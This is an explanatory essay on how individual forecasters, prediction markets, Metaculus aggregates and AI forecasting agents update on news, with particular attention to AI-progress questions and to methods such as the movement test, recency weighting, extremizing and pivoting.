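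In an experiment with 500 people, Augenblick and colleagues controlled the strength of the evidence and found that participants treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Participants began to underreact when the evidence was strong enough to justify moving a forecast from 50% to about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If forecasters treat AI news in the same way, they will overreact to a routine benchmark score when forecasting 2040 and underreact to a decisive result when forecasting next month. Findings from sport and share prices are not enough to show that forecasters do this with AI news, but they are a reason to test short-range and long-range AI questions separately.

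Recent work on prediction markets finds more underreaction. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, studied 1,438 basketball games on Kalshi between April 2025 and May 2026. They estimated each team's chance of winning from the state of the game and compared minute-by-minute changes in that estimate with changes in the price. When the estimate rose by 10 points, the price rose by only about 6.4 points in the same minute. The price then kept drifting in the same direction over the next few minutes, which suggests that traders were slow to react and that the gap was not only due to errors in the estimates. The lag was worse when few people were trading. Trading costs would still have wiped out the profit from betting on the drift.

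*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket depends on the subject and on the time left before a question resolves. Political prices in particular are often too close to 50%, which in the movement test counts as moving too little. A platform's good record on sport therefore doesn't show that it reacts correctly to news about AI.

### Tests on Metaculus

The early study of about 1,000 Metaculus questions found momentum only on the most heavily forecast ones, where a ten-point jump predicted about one more point in the same direction the next day. The author had to search hard to find even that, and had little confidence that it applied to any particular question.

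Correlations between successive daily changes are also a weak way to detect underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who treated every piece of evidence as 15% weaker than it was. With 100 questions, the movement test detected the error 63% of the time, and a test of successive changes detected it only 14% of the time. Both tests are more likely to detect it with a thousand questions, but the absence of momentum in the Metaculus data is not strong evidence that Metaculus users react fully.

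In *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (March 2023), Vasco Grilo applied the movement test to 5,335 Metaculus questions, including 199 about AI, over the second half of each question's life. He could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were updated correctly. However, he tested each question separately and averaged the results, and a single question rarely contains enough movement to reject that hypothesis.

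When the questions are pooled, however, average movement exceeds the average fall in uncertainty. Grilo's averages are 0.0238 for movement and 0.0191 for the fall in uncertainty, a ratio of 1.25. For AI questions they are 0.0219 and 0.0144, a ratio of 1.5. These ratios are rough, partly because Grilo included questions about quantities, such as dates, for which p(1 − p) does not measure uncertainty correctly. The AI sample is also small. Its total movement is about 4.4, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when the total is at least 3. The figures suggest that forecasts move too much rather than too little, but they can't establish it.

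Grilo also found that questions with more movement had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.26 across 1,374 questions. Some commenters pointed out that surprising events cause both. If something happens that everyone had put at 10%, the forecast has to move a long way and the earlier forecasts score badly, even if every revision was correct. The correlation therefore doesn't show that updating makes forecasts worse, which one commenter said it would mean at face value. On AI questions, the link between excess movement and poor scores rests on only 33 questions. It was the only one of 17 measures to reach the usual 5% significance threshold on those questions, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

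The same analysis highlighted Metaculus' weak scores on AI. Metaculus' track record page showed an average Brier score of 0.126 for all questions but 0.237 for the AI category, close to the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus objected that this category covered only some of its AI questions, and that the score on all 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions was 0.207.

Even a perfect forecaster can get a score like that. If an event's true probability is p, the expected Brier score for forecasting p is p(1 − p), so correct forecasts of 29% or 71% have an expected score of about 0.206. In Metaculus' simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on these questions almost a quarter of the time. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier review, found a score of 0.2027 when perfect calibration would have led to 0.2032. The crowd was therefore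 uncertain about AI, but apparently about as much as it should have been. It also did clearly better than a naive guess on questions about quantities.

These results are dated because they cover questions that resolved before the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and there was much less AI news to react to then. Some later tests examine AI systems as forecasters. *Martingale Score* (2025), for example, used questions from Metaculus and Polymarket to test whether language models stay too close to their initial views as they reason. That test doesn't measure how the human crowd reacts to AI progress.

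### Testing forecasts about AI

Noise will inflate the measured movement when anyone repeats Grilo's analysis on recent AI questions. If random errors in a forecast have a standard deviation of σ and are independent from one reading to the next, they add 2σ² to expected movement at every step. If σ is one percentage point, daily readings add 0.073 in a year, almost a third of the lifetime movement of a question that starts at 50%. On a question with few forecasters, one newcomer with an unusual opinion can easily cause errors of that size. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, notes that Augenblick and Rabin calculate this inflation but do not correct for it. Using weekly readings would cut the inflation to about a seventh, and the theorem would still apply because it holds for any interval between readings.

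Slow updating is harder to interpret in an aggregate than in one person's forecasts. A combined forecast can move too little because its members underreact or because it still includes stale forecasts, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

Forecasts of dates need a different test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if we don't know how uncertain a forecaster is, any amount of movement in an expected value, unlike in a probability, can be consistent with Bayes' rule. The AI Futures Project's median dates therefore can't be tested on their own. Researchers could instead track the probability that the same forecasts give to the event happening by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030.

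Forecasts about AI also move together. When a laboratory releases a strong model, forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and the arrival of AGI may all change on the same day. If the excess movements of 100 questions have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of about three independent questions. Augenblick and Rabin adjusted for shared news in their forecasting data, but they had 291 events from around the world to work with.

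To find out whether forecasters lag specifically after major announcements, researchers could apply the test only to the month after each release. They would have to choose the releases without looking at the forecasts, since picking the largest jumps would bias the result. They would also need a lot of data. Total movement of 3 equals 1,200 changes of five points, and many of those changes would be responses to the same few models.

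## Whether small, frequent revisions are more accurate

The movement test compares a record of forecasts with what Bayes' rule allows. Another approach is to study how the most accurate forecasters revise. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) did this in *Small steps to accuracy*, using data from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Participants made more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions about world politics.

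The main analysis covers 481 questions and the 515 people who revised their forecasts on at least ten of them. These people worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. The median question was open for 81 days. The average participant made only two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and the average revision was 20 percentage points.

Atanasov and colleagues measured how often forecasters made new forecasts, how large their revisions were, and how often they restated an old forecast. Suppose someone gives Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing power in Syria, enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Their frequency is three forecasts, because the repeated 25% doesn't count. Their two revisions, of 20 and 36 points, average 28 points. They restated an old forecast in one of their four entries.

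Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's revision habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, because a surprising event can cause both large revisions and poor scores. The table shows the Brier scores that their statistical model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is average in other respects. Their version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

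| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that restate the old forecast | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The low and high values are one standard deviation from the average, where the score is 0.36. Frequency and size matter about equally, and restating an old forecast matters less. When the researchers split people at the median on both frequency and size, those who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.29 and those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.43.

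A separate analysis covered 175 of the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, who made about five forecasts per question and revised by 11 points on average. The size of their revisions predicted their accuracy as strongly as in the main group. The link between revision frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and no longer statistically significant, perhaps because people who already revise often gain less from revising more.

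### What this implies for a single revision

These findings compare people, so they don't show that making a particular revision smaller would improve it. People who made small revisions were already more accurate with their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. In the last third of the time a question was open, the size of their revisions no longer predicted their accuracy. People who revised frequently were no more accurate than others at first but were much more accurate by the end.

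Suppose the right forecast is 25%. A forecaster who starts at 20% needs to move five points, while one who starts at 60% needs to move 35. The first forecaster will probably score better, but the second would not match that score by moving only five points.

Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each participant's forecasts as if every revision had been larger or smaller. Shrinking the revisions made final forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while enlarging them by 20–30% made them about 0.3% more accurate. About 65% of participants would have been more accurate with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. Even people who usually made small revisions would have been slightly more accurate with larger ones.

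The movement test seems to contradict this, because it suggests that the same participants moved too much. Excess movement, which should average zero, was 0.074 among people who made large revisions and 0.006 among people who made small ones. The results could both be correct if people overreacted to minor news along the way but moved too little as the answer became clear. The recalculation scored only final forecasts, while the movement test counts every change.

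The tournament's organisers also randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training on how to find base rates (how often similar events happened in the past), combine sources and respond to new information. Training made people about 8–10% more accurate. Trained people's revisions were 12% smaller, averaging 19 points instead of 22, and about 15% more frequent, although the difference in frequency was not quite statistically significant. The researchers concluded in Scientific American that people can learn techniques for updating their beliefs.

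It is harder to tell whether the smaller revisions caused the better accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the benefit of training, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%. But the organisers randomised only the training. Learning to start from base rates could improve first forecasts, which would raise accuracy and leave less to revise. The training never told people to make small revisions, and the researchers warn that such advice alone would probably not help.

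Attentiveness might explain some small revisions, since someone who checks the news every day can respond to a gradual 20-point change in four steps of five points. People who revised more often did make smaller revisions, but the correlation was only −0.26. People who made small revisions scored higher on tests of reasoning but didn't click on more news links than others. Frequent revisers followed more news and knew more about politics.

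The choice of questions may matter more for AI. Timing affected the answer to 92% of the tournament's questions, and 77% of those with a clear status quo ended without a change. A good forecast on such a question often falls towards zero in small steps. On the other questions, where something changed or timing was irrelevant, people who made small revisions had an advantage only about a third as large, and it was not statistically significant. Only 165 people answered enough of these questions, so the advantage may still be real.

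Forecasting questions about AI often resolve in favor of change, and a single piece of news can carry a lot of information. The release of GPT-6 Astra, for example, settled any question about whether OpenAI would pass 50% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Atanasov and colleagues say their findings may not apply to clinical trials and professional sport, because a single event or set of data can change the forecast a lot in those fields.

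### Weak and strong evidence

How much to revise a forecast depends on how strong the evidence is. Participants misjudged that strength in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues. A computer chose one of two decks at random and drew a card from it. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw the card's suit, and gave the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers could calculate the correct probability, which nobody can do for news about AI.

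Let S be the strength of the evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On average, participants behaved as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

Because the exponent is below 1, this formula makes weak evidence look stronger and strong evidence look weaker. The table applies it to someone who starts at 50%.

| True likelihood ratio | Treated as | Correct forecast | Predicted forecast |
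|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95.2% | 88.3% |

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is, so they lean towards the strength they usually expect. This would make them overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Participants who did worse on a short reasoning test made larger errors of both kinds, and practice during the experiment reduced both.

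A gain of a point or two on a familiar benchmark is usually weak evidence about general AI. The formula predicts that forecasters will overreact to it only slightly, but the errors could add up. After ten independent results in the same direction, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, a forecast of 50% should rise to 72%, but someone who slightly overreacted to each would reach 81%. The real error may be smaller, since participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards.

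The formula predicts the opposite error, underreaction, for a major surprise, but the error will often be small on a broad target question. In the earlier example with fast and slow progress, a result ten times as likely under fast progress should raise the forecast from 40% to 56%. Someone who treated the ratio as 5.3 would raise it only to 54%. Underreaction matters more on narrower questions that a result nearly settles.

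People also misjudge which evidence is worth having. When participants had to pay for cards, they bought too many weak clues and too few strong ones. A forecaster with the same tendency might follow every change on a leaderboard and neglect the few tests that could be much more informative.

### How AI systems revise their forecasts

AI systems now make forecasts too, and some trade on prediction markets, where their mistakes can affect the price directly. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested six small language models using a method called EVOLVECAST. They made 1,613 pairs of yes-or-no Metaculus questions and news items. Each model rated the likelihood of the event from 1 to 10, once without the news and once with it. They compared the change in each model's rating with the change in the Metaculus community prediction,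 and concluded that the models responded far too weakly.

Yuan and colleagues' numbers don't clearly support this conclusion. The best model matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or none) 35% of the time, while random guessing would match it 33% of the time. When the researchers asked only for the direction, one model reached 49%. The typical gap between a model's change and the crowd's was about 15 points, but the model could have moved either too little or too much. Jhang (2026) also notes in *Hearsay or Fact?* that Yuan and colleagues don't directly compare how far models and people moved.

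The comparison also favours the crowd, because the crowd's change reflects everything that happened since the question opened, while the model receives only one short news item. A scale from 1 to 10 can't record a revision of five percentage points. However, missing information doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd slightly less often when they also received all the earlier news.

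Jhang tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday situations instead of forecasts. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest it has rained, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 combinations of model and setup, the average change in probability was in the right direction, ranging from 16 to 29 points. Most models moved less if the new information began with "Someone said that", which is reasonable for hearsay. But nobody knows the correct size of these changes, so the experiment cannot show whether the models overreact or underreact.

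*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent to the human tournament, a simulation in which AI agents answered 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal. On each simulated day, the agents could search that day's news and revise any forecast. They had to think of the possible answers themselves and give each a probability. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave the correct answer the highest probability on 25% of the questions.

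GPT-5.5 got 31.2% of questions right when it made a fresh forecast for each one separately on the day before it resolved, compared with 24.8% when it revised earlier forecasts as the news arrived. This suggests that it stayed too close to its earlier answers when revising, although considering one question at a time may also have helped. The fresh forecasts were not clearly better on a version of the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of the probabilities assigned.

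Goel and colleagues also started several agents from the weakest agent's poor forecasts. All of them improved, but none reached the score they would have received for making no forecasts at all, even though they could see that their forecasts were scoring badly. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial number. They may have contributed to it by instructing the agents not to reconsider a question from scratch without specific new evidence, which is sensible when a forecast is good but makes a bad one less likely to be corrected.

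Frequent revisions did not help without new information. When GPT-5.5 received no news after the first day, its accuracy fell to 17.9%. It kept revising its forecasts, became more confident each time, and eventually scored worse than if it had made none.

In another test, three copies of an older DeepSeek model could see the average of their forecasts and moved towards it, although their instructions rewarded them for being more accurate than the others. Frequent small revisions by AI agents may therefore reflect repeated reasoning or imitation rather than news. All the agents in these tests used models older than GPT-6, so newer models may revise better.

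### When a large revision is better

A simple calculation shows when caution is expensive. If the right probability is p and someone forecasts q, their expected Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, is worse than the best possible by

(q − p)²

Stopping two points short of the right forecast adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, while stopping 20 points short adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. Forecasters therefore lose little accuracy by responding slightly too slowly to routine news, but they can lose a lot by spreading a large, justified change over several weeks.

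The research supports checking for news often and expecting most revisions to be small, at least for someone who started with a careful forecast. It doesn't support limiting the size of a revision. A forecaster should make a large revision when a result nearly settles the question, or when they realise their old forecast was badly wrong. Estimating the probability again without looking at the old forecast may help, although the evidence from GPT-5.5 is mixed.

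Atanasov and colleagues suggest using people's revision habits to identify good forecasters when there is no record of their accuracy, including on questions about new technologies that will take many years to resolve. A record of accuracy is more useful where one exists. Once the researchers took past accuracy into account, the link between revision size and accuracy was only about a quarter as strong. On AI questions, judging people by the size of their revisions could also favour the wrong forecasters, because someone who correctly moved from 10% to 60% after a decisive result would look less skilled than someone who moved only to 15%.

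## How individual revisions reach the aggregate

Suppose 100 forecasters all give a target question 30%. A laboratory announces a result that justifies 40%, and within a day 15 of the forecasters change their estimates to 40%. The other 85 have not looked at the question again. The table shows what readers would see at this point and after everyone has revised.

| Aggregator | After 15 revisions | After 100 revisions |
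|---|---|---|
| Median | 30% | 40% |
| Mean | 31.5% | 40% |
| Average of the log-odds | 31.4% | 40% |
| Median with Metaculus's recency weights | 40% | 40% |
| Market in which only the 15 trade | 40% | 40% |
| Panel between two surveys | 30% | 40%, at the next survey |

The same 15 revisions can therefore look like a jump, a small step or no reaction at all.

### Medians, means and recency weights

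The median is the middle forecast, so it stays at 30% until half the forecasters have moved. This protects readers from a few wild forecasts, but it also means that the first few revisions after news don't change the median. The mean rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each revision.

Metaculus calculates its recency-weighted median by sorting the forecasters' latest entries from oldest to newest and giving entry number i a weight proportional to e^√i. This formula comes from an older description of the method. The October 2025 version of Metaculus's FAQ still describes a recency-weighted median, meant to respond to big changes of opinion without giving outliers much influence. If Metaculus has since changed how quickly the weights fall, the thresholds below will differ, but the general behaviour will be the same.

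With 100 forecasters, the newest entry has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, and the oldest has a weight of about 2.7. The 15 newest entries carry 58% of the total weight, so the weighted median is 40%. After only 12 revisions, the revised entries would carry 49.8%, and the community prediction would still be 30%. The 13th revision moves it to 40%. Real forecasts are more spread out, so the community prediction usually passes through the values in between. On a question with 1,000 forecasters, the newest 42 entries carry half the weight, so moving the median in a large crowd takes more revisions, but from a smaller share of forecasters.

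The weights depend on the order of the entries, not their dates, as a Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*. A forecast from last year may still be among the newest on a quiet question, while a forecast on a busy question can lose most of its weight in an afternoon. This suits AI news because a major result usually brings a burst of new entries.

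The first forecasters to revise may not be typical. Suppose the result persuades 15 forecasters to move to 55%, while the other 85 would stay at 30% if they thought about it. The median of everyone's considered opinion is 30% and the mean is about 34%, but the community prediction is 55%. The others can correct this by "reaffirming" their forecasts, which records them again as new entries. If 15 of them did so, the community prediction would return to 30%. But people may be less inclined to record an unchanged opinion than a changed one, so the community prediction could stay too high for some time.

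Weights of this kind also give more influence to anyone who enters forecasts constantly. Among 100 forecasters, 13 AI systems that renewed their forecasts every hour would always hold more than half the weight. Metaculus leaves bots out of its aggregates by default.

### Stale forecasts

Many forecasters answer a question only once. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes expert forecasts of 166 events in world politics. The median expert made one forecast per question and the mean was 1.8, although one person made 131 on a single question.

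An old entry may be out of date, or its author may have seen the news and decided that it changes nothing. The aggregator usually can't distinguish these cases. Metaculus lets forecasters withdraw their forecasts, which then stop counting toward the community prediction. In a Metaculus FAQ example that leaves out recency weights, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops from 60% to 50% without anyone changing their mind.

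Stale forecasts on questions with a deadline are also likely to be too high. If someone gave an event a 30% chance of happening within a year and it hasn't happened after six months, their forecast should have fallen to about 16%, assuming a constant hazard rate. If they never update it, their 30% stays in the aggregate. An aggregate that looks slow to rise after a good result may therefore have been too high just before it.

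Research supports giving newer forecasts more weight, within limits. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compares methods on 899 questions. Weighting forecasts by recency, as Metaculus does, improved the Brier score of the mean from 0.138 to 0.122. The choice between mean, median and log-odds average mattered less, since without recency weights the median scored 0.134 and the log-odds average 0.130.

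Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, tested other weighting schemes on 650 Metaculus questions, which on average were open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts. The unweighted median scored 0.143, and so did using only the newest 20% of forecasts. Reducing the weight by a tenth with each step back from the newest forecast scored 0.151, worse than the unweighted median. That scheme always gives half the weight to the newest seven forecasts, whereas Metaculus's formula would spread half the weight over about the newest 40 on a question with 893 forecasters. The scheme probably did worse because it discounted old forecasts too fast and lost useful opinions.

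Their own method scored 0.137. It looks for the last time the crowd changed its mind. For each past moment, it compares how many forecasts before and after fell into each of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and calculates the probability that the most recent change happened then. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after that change. If opinion has clearly shifted, forecasts from before the shift get almost no weight. Otherwise, the weights decline gradually with age.

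This method works well for a dramatic announcement but less well for an ordinary one, because a move from 25% to 35% stays inside one band and the comparison can't detect it. The method also follows the crowd when the crowd is wrong. Of the eight questions that Hassoun and colleagues show in detail, it tracked correct changes of opinion on four and mistaken changes on the other four.

Staleness may also help explain why selecting the best forecasters often fails. The Metaculus employee's analysis compared the whole crowd with its best 5 to 30 members by past performance, and the best never clearly won. As the post notes, ten excellent forecasters who meet for one afternoon might beat 200 ordinary ones that day, but the 200 will keep revising their forecasts over the next two years. A commenter suggested that this continued revising could explain the entire result.

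### Market prices

A market price can move without most traders changing their minds. If the 85 people who missed the news have no orders in the market, the other 15 can trade among themselves at 40 cents. If the 85 do have orders and still believe 30%, they will sell to the 15 as the price rises, and the final price depends on how much money each group has. In a standard model where all traders bet to maximise the long-run growth of their funds, the price equals the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth. With equal wealth, the price would be 31.5 cents, the same as the unweighted mean. If the 15 had as much money as the other 85 combined, it would be 35 cents.

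Markets therefore react quickly when a few well-funded people are paying attention, but that does not make them more accurate overall. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) cites an earlier finding that polls of forecasting teams beat prediction markets once the organisers discounted old forecasts, gave better forecasters more weight and recalibrated the result.

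On distant questions, traders also have to tie up their money. Suppose a contract pays a dollar in ten years if an event happens, every trader believes the event has a 40% chance, and safe investments earn 4% a year. The contract's expected payout is 40 cents, so it is worth at most 27 cents to buyers now. The opposite contract, which pays if the event does not happen, is worth 41 cents now, so betting against the event is worthwhile only if the original contract trades above 59 cents. Between 27 and 59 cents, no trader expects to beat the safe investment by buying either contract and holding it. If the original contract traded at 30 cents before a public result, it could stay there even if the result moved every trader's estimate to 40%.

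With two years to go, the range is only 37 to 45 cents. An exchange that pays interest on open positions also narrows the range, and traders can profit sooner if they expect others to push up the price. But a market on AI in the late 2030s could fail to react to news for reasons unrelated to what traders think of the news.

A price also depends on the wording of the contract. A hypothetical contract might pay if a model scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, without naming a setup. GPT-6.2 Astra passed that mark only with an adapted harness, so a price of 80 cents after the announcement would reflect doubt about the exchange's ruling, not about the model. Metaculus can annul a question whose text does not cover what happened, and then it scores nobody. Its forecasters can therefore largely ignore that possibility, while traders have to consider how an exchange would pay out.

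Such delays and disputes make any price chart harder to interpret, including the one for the 2025 Olympiad market, which fell before the gold medal.

### Panels surveyed in waves

A panel's aggregate forecast can change only when the panel is surveyed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, so a result published at a random time between those surveys could not affect the aggregate until an average of four and a half months later.

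However, a survey has everyone consider the question at about the same time, including people who think the news is unimportant, so it avoids both stale entries and the self-selection of the first people to revise. If a result appears while the survey is running, as METR's figure for the Mythos preview did on 8 May 2026, the aggregate mixes answers given before and after it. If 45 panelists have already answered 30% and 55 then answer 40%, the median is 40% and the mean is 35.5%. Organisers who record the date of each answer can compare early and late respondents, which measures the reaction better than comparing surveys months apart.

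Panels can also collect reasons, which sometimes matter more than the forecasts themselves. In February 2026 the panel's organisers reported when members expected AI to beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many superforecasters argued in their written answers that such a win would not show much. They noted that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement. One added that because new AI systems are tested every two weeks, a system would eventually beat the baseline by chance.

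Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in this reading. Still, the answers indicate how these people would react if AI passed the baseline. Their forecasts about AI in general should hardly change, and a reader who knew only that the median forecast was 2028 could mistake so small a change for a failure to update.

### News that everyone has seen

Even after every forecaster has revised, the aggregate may change by the wrong amount, because some averaging methods distort the effect of news that all the forecasters share.

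If two forecasters are at 10% and 50%, and both think a public result has a likelihood ratio of 2, the result doubles their odds and moves them to 18% and 67%. Averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 25% before the result and 40% after it, so the aggregate odds also double, from 1:3 to 2:3. Averaging log-odds always preserves the doubling, because each forecaster's log-odds rise by the same 0.69 and the average therefore rises by 0.69. The mean probability goes from 30% to 42%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.7. The median's odds double if there is a single middle forecaster, since doubling everyone's odds leaves the same person in the middle.

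Many aggregators also extremize, which means they multiply the average log-odds by a number above 1 to push the probability away from 50%. They do this because averaging dilutes private information. Suppose a question starts at 50% and two people each find a different, independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each forecasts 67%, so the average is also 67%, but the two clues together justify odds of 4:1, or 80%. Multiplying the average log-odds by 2 gives that 80%. If both people found the same clue, however, 80% is too high and the forecast should stay at 67%.

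A public result is the same clue for everyone. With a factor of 1.5, a shared likelihood ratio of 2 becomes 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Suppose the forecasters' average is 30%, which the aggregator extremizes to 22%. After the result, the average is 46% and the published number is 44%. If 22% was right beforehand, the news justified a rise only to 36%. The aggregator could avoid this by extremizing the old average and adding the news once:

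new log-odds = 1.5 × old average log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

This requires someone to separate the news from everything else the forecasters know, which is rarely easy.

Extremizing helps on many ordinary questions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, extremizing by a factor of 1.6 improved the unweighted mean's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.127. The results on AI are mixed. Until November 2024, Metaculus maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which extremized forecasts and gave more weight to people with better records. In Metaculus's review of its AI questions, this aggregate beat the community prediction on the 64 yes-or-no questions, scoring 0.182 against 0.207. On the 88 questions about quantities and dates it did slightly worse, with an error of 0.103 against 0.096. Metaculus explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions where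 it did worst, and that extremizing increased this overconfidence.

Automated forecasters use a similar correction. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems apply Platt scaling as a last step, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, both fitted to past questions. In one case this improved the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. If the multiplier is above 1, it also amplifies the effect of public news on the forecast. The same review found that capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the practice most closely associated with success among winning bots in an autumn 2025 survey. Capping limits the damage from such amplification.

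### Separating private from shared information

The ideal correction would give private information more weight without changing the weight on public information. Research on company earnings shows why this is difficult. In *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) prove that the mean of analysts' forecasts gives too much weight to information all the analysts share. They recommend adding a positive multiple of the mean's latest change to the mean itself.

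For example, suppose analysts agree that a company will earn $1.00 a share. Each then learns something different, and their combined information supports an estimate of $1.20. Each analyst has only one unreliable clue, so on average they correctly move halfway, and the mean rises to $1.10. Adding the 10-cent change to the mean again gives $1.20, the estimate their combined information supports.

But suppose the company publishes a figure that justifies $1.10. The mean again rises to $1.10, but adding another 10 cents would be a mistake. The mean rises by 10 cents in both cases, so the size of the rise can't show which correction is needed. For AI forecasts in the week after a famous result, the second case is more likely.

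Asking an extra question can help to distinguish the two. In Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), each person gives their own estimate and also guesses the average of everyone else's. People with private information know that others lack it, so they expect the others to be closer to what everyone knows. The gap between the two averages therefore reveals how the private information is pulling. The simplest version, the minimal pivot, is

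new estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess about others)

Suppose people are estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. They have all seen the same set of flips, which suggests 30%, and each has also seen an equally informative private set. The private sets average 40%, so the estimates average 35%. Each person expects the others to have private evidence too, but can only guess what it shows from their own, so their guesses of others' estimates average 32.5%. The minimal pivot gives 37.5%, compared with the correct 40%.

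Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes adding twice the gap, which gives exactly 40% here. He proves that, for large crowds with this kind of information, this is the largest multiple that never does worse on average than the plain mean. The table shows the typical errors (root mean squared) he found using Palley and Soll's data, in percentage points for the coins.

| Task | Mean | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
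|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, only some people have private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins, some people share the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The improvement was smaller and not statistically significant when the better-informed people all had the same extra flips. In an appendix, Palley and Soll report that the minimal pivot helped most with coins whose true rate was near 50% and least near 0% or 100%, so it may do little for forecasts of very unlikely events.

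When news is public, pivoting can count it just once. If everyone raises their own estimate by ten points and expects everyone else to do the same, the average estimate and the average prediction of others' estimates both rise by ten. The gap between them stays the same, so the corrected estimate also rises by ten. A panel on AI could easily collect these predictions, but the method has a stronger record on coins and trivia than on forecasts of real events. In Rilling's comparison, both pivots reduced the error for first-round games in a college basketball tournament only from 0.434 to 0.431.

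### Averages that underreact

Economists have found that an average can react too little to news even when its members react too much. The usual test comes from Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who in 2015 examined whether revisions predict later errors:

outcome − new forecast = β × (new forecast − old forecast)

If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecast moved too little. If β is negative, the forecast moved too far. In the opening example, the mean rises by 1.5 points when it should rise by 10, so it is 8.5 points short and β is about 5.7. If half the forecasters had revised, β would be 1.

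The problem of stale forecasts also appears in what economists call "sticky information" models, in which only some people take in the news at any time. According to Jeff Fuhrer (2018), Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest that averages of survey forecasts fit the main predictions of these models.

Another cause would remain even if everyone revised every day. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the test to forecasts of macroeconomic and financial variables. Individual forecasters typically overreacted, but the consensus underreacted relative to what their combined information would have justified. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to how information is dispersed among forecasters.

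Suppose everyone expects inflation of 3%, and it will actually be 4%. Each forecaster has a private indicator, and the indicators average 4%, but each is so unreliable that its owner should move only 30% of the way towards it. The forecasts would then average 3.3%. If people overreact and move halfway, the average is 3.5%. Every forecaster has then moved too far given what they know, but the average is still half a point too low, because each of them discounts their indicator for errors that would cancel out if someone pooled the indicators.

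If everyone instead sees the same published indicator of 4%, with the same reliability, pooling their forecasts adds no information. The right forecast for each person and for the group is 3.3%. People who move halfway to 4% reach 3.5%, and so does their average. The average forecast therefore overreacts to a fully public result as much as individuals do, so the finding about consensus forecasts is a poor reason to expect underreaction to a famous AI announcement.

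The average forecast could still underreact somewhat to a public result because forecasters may not share the same understanding of it. Everyone may know that an AI system proved a theorem, while only some forecasters know how similar the proof is to earlier ones. If those forecasters each revise cautiously in the same direction, their average will be too cautious.

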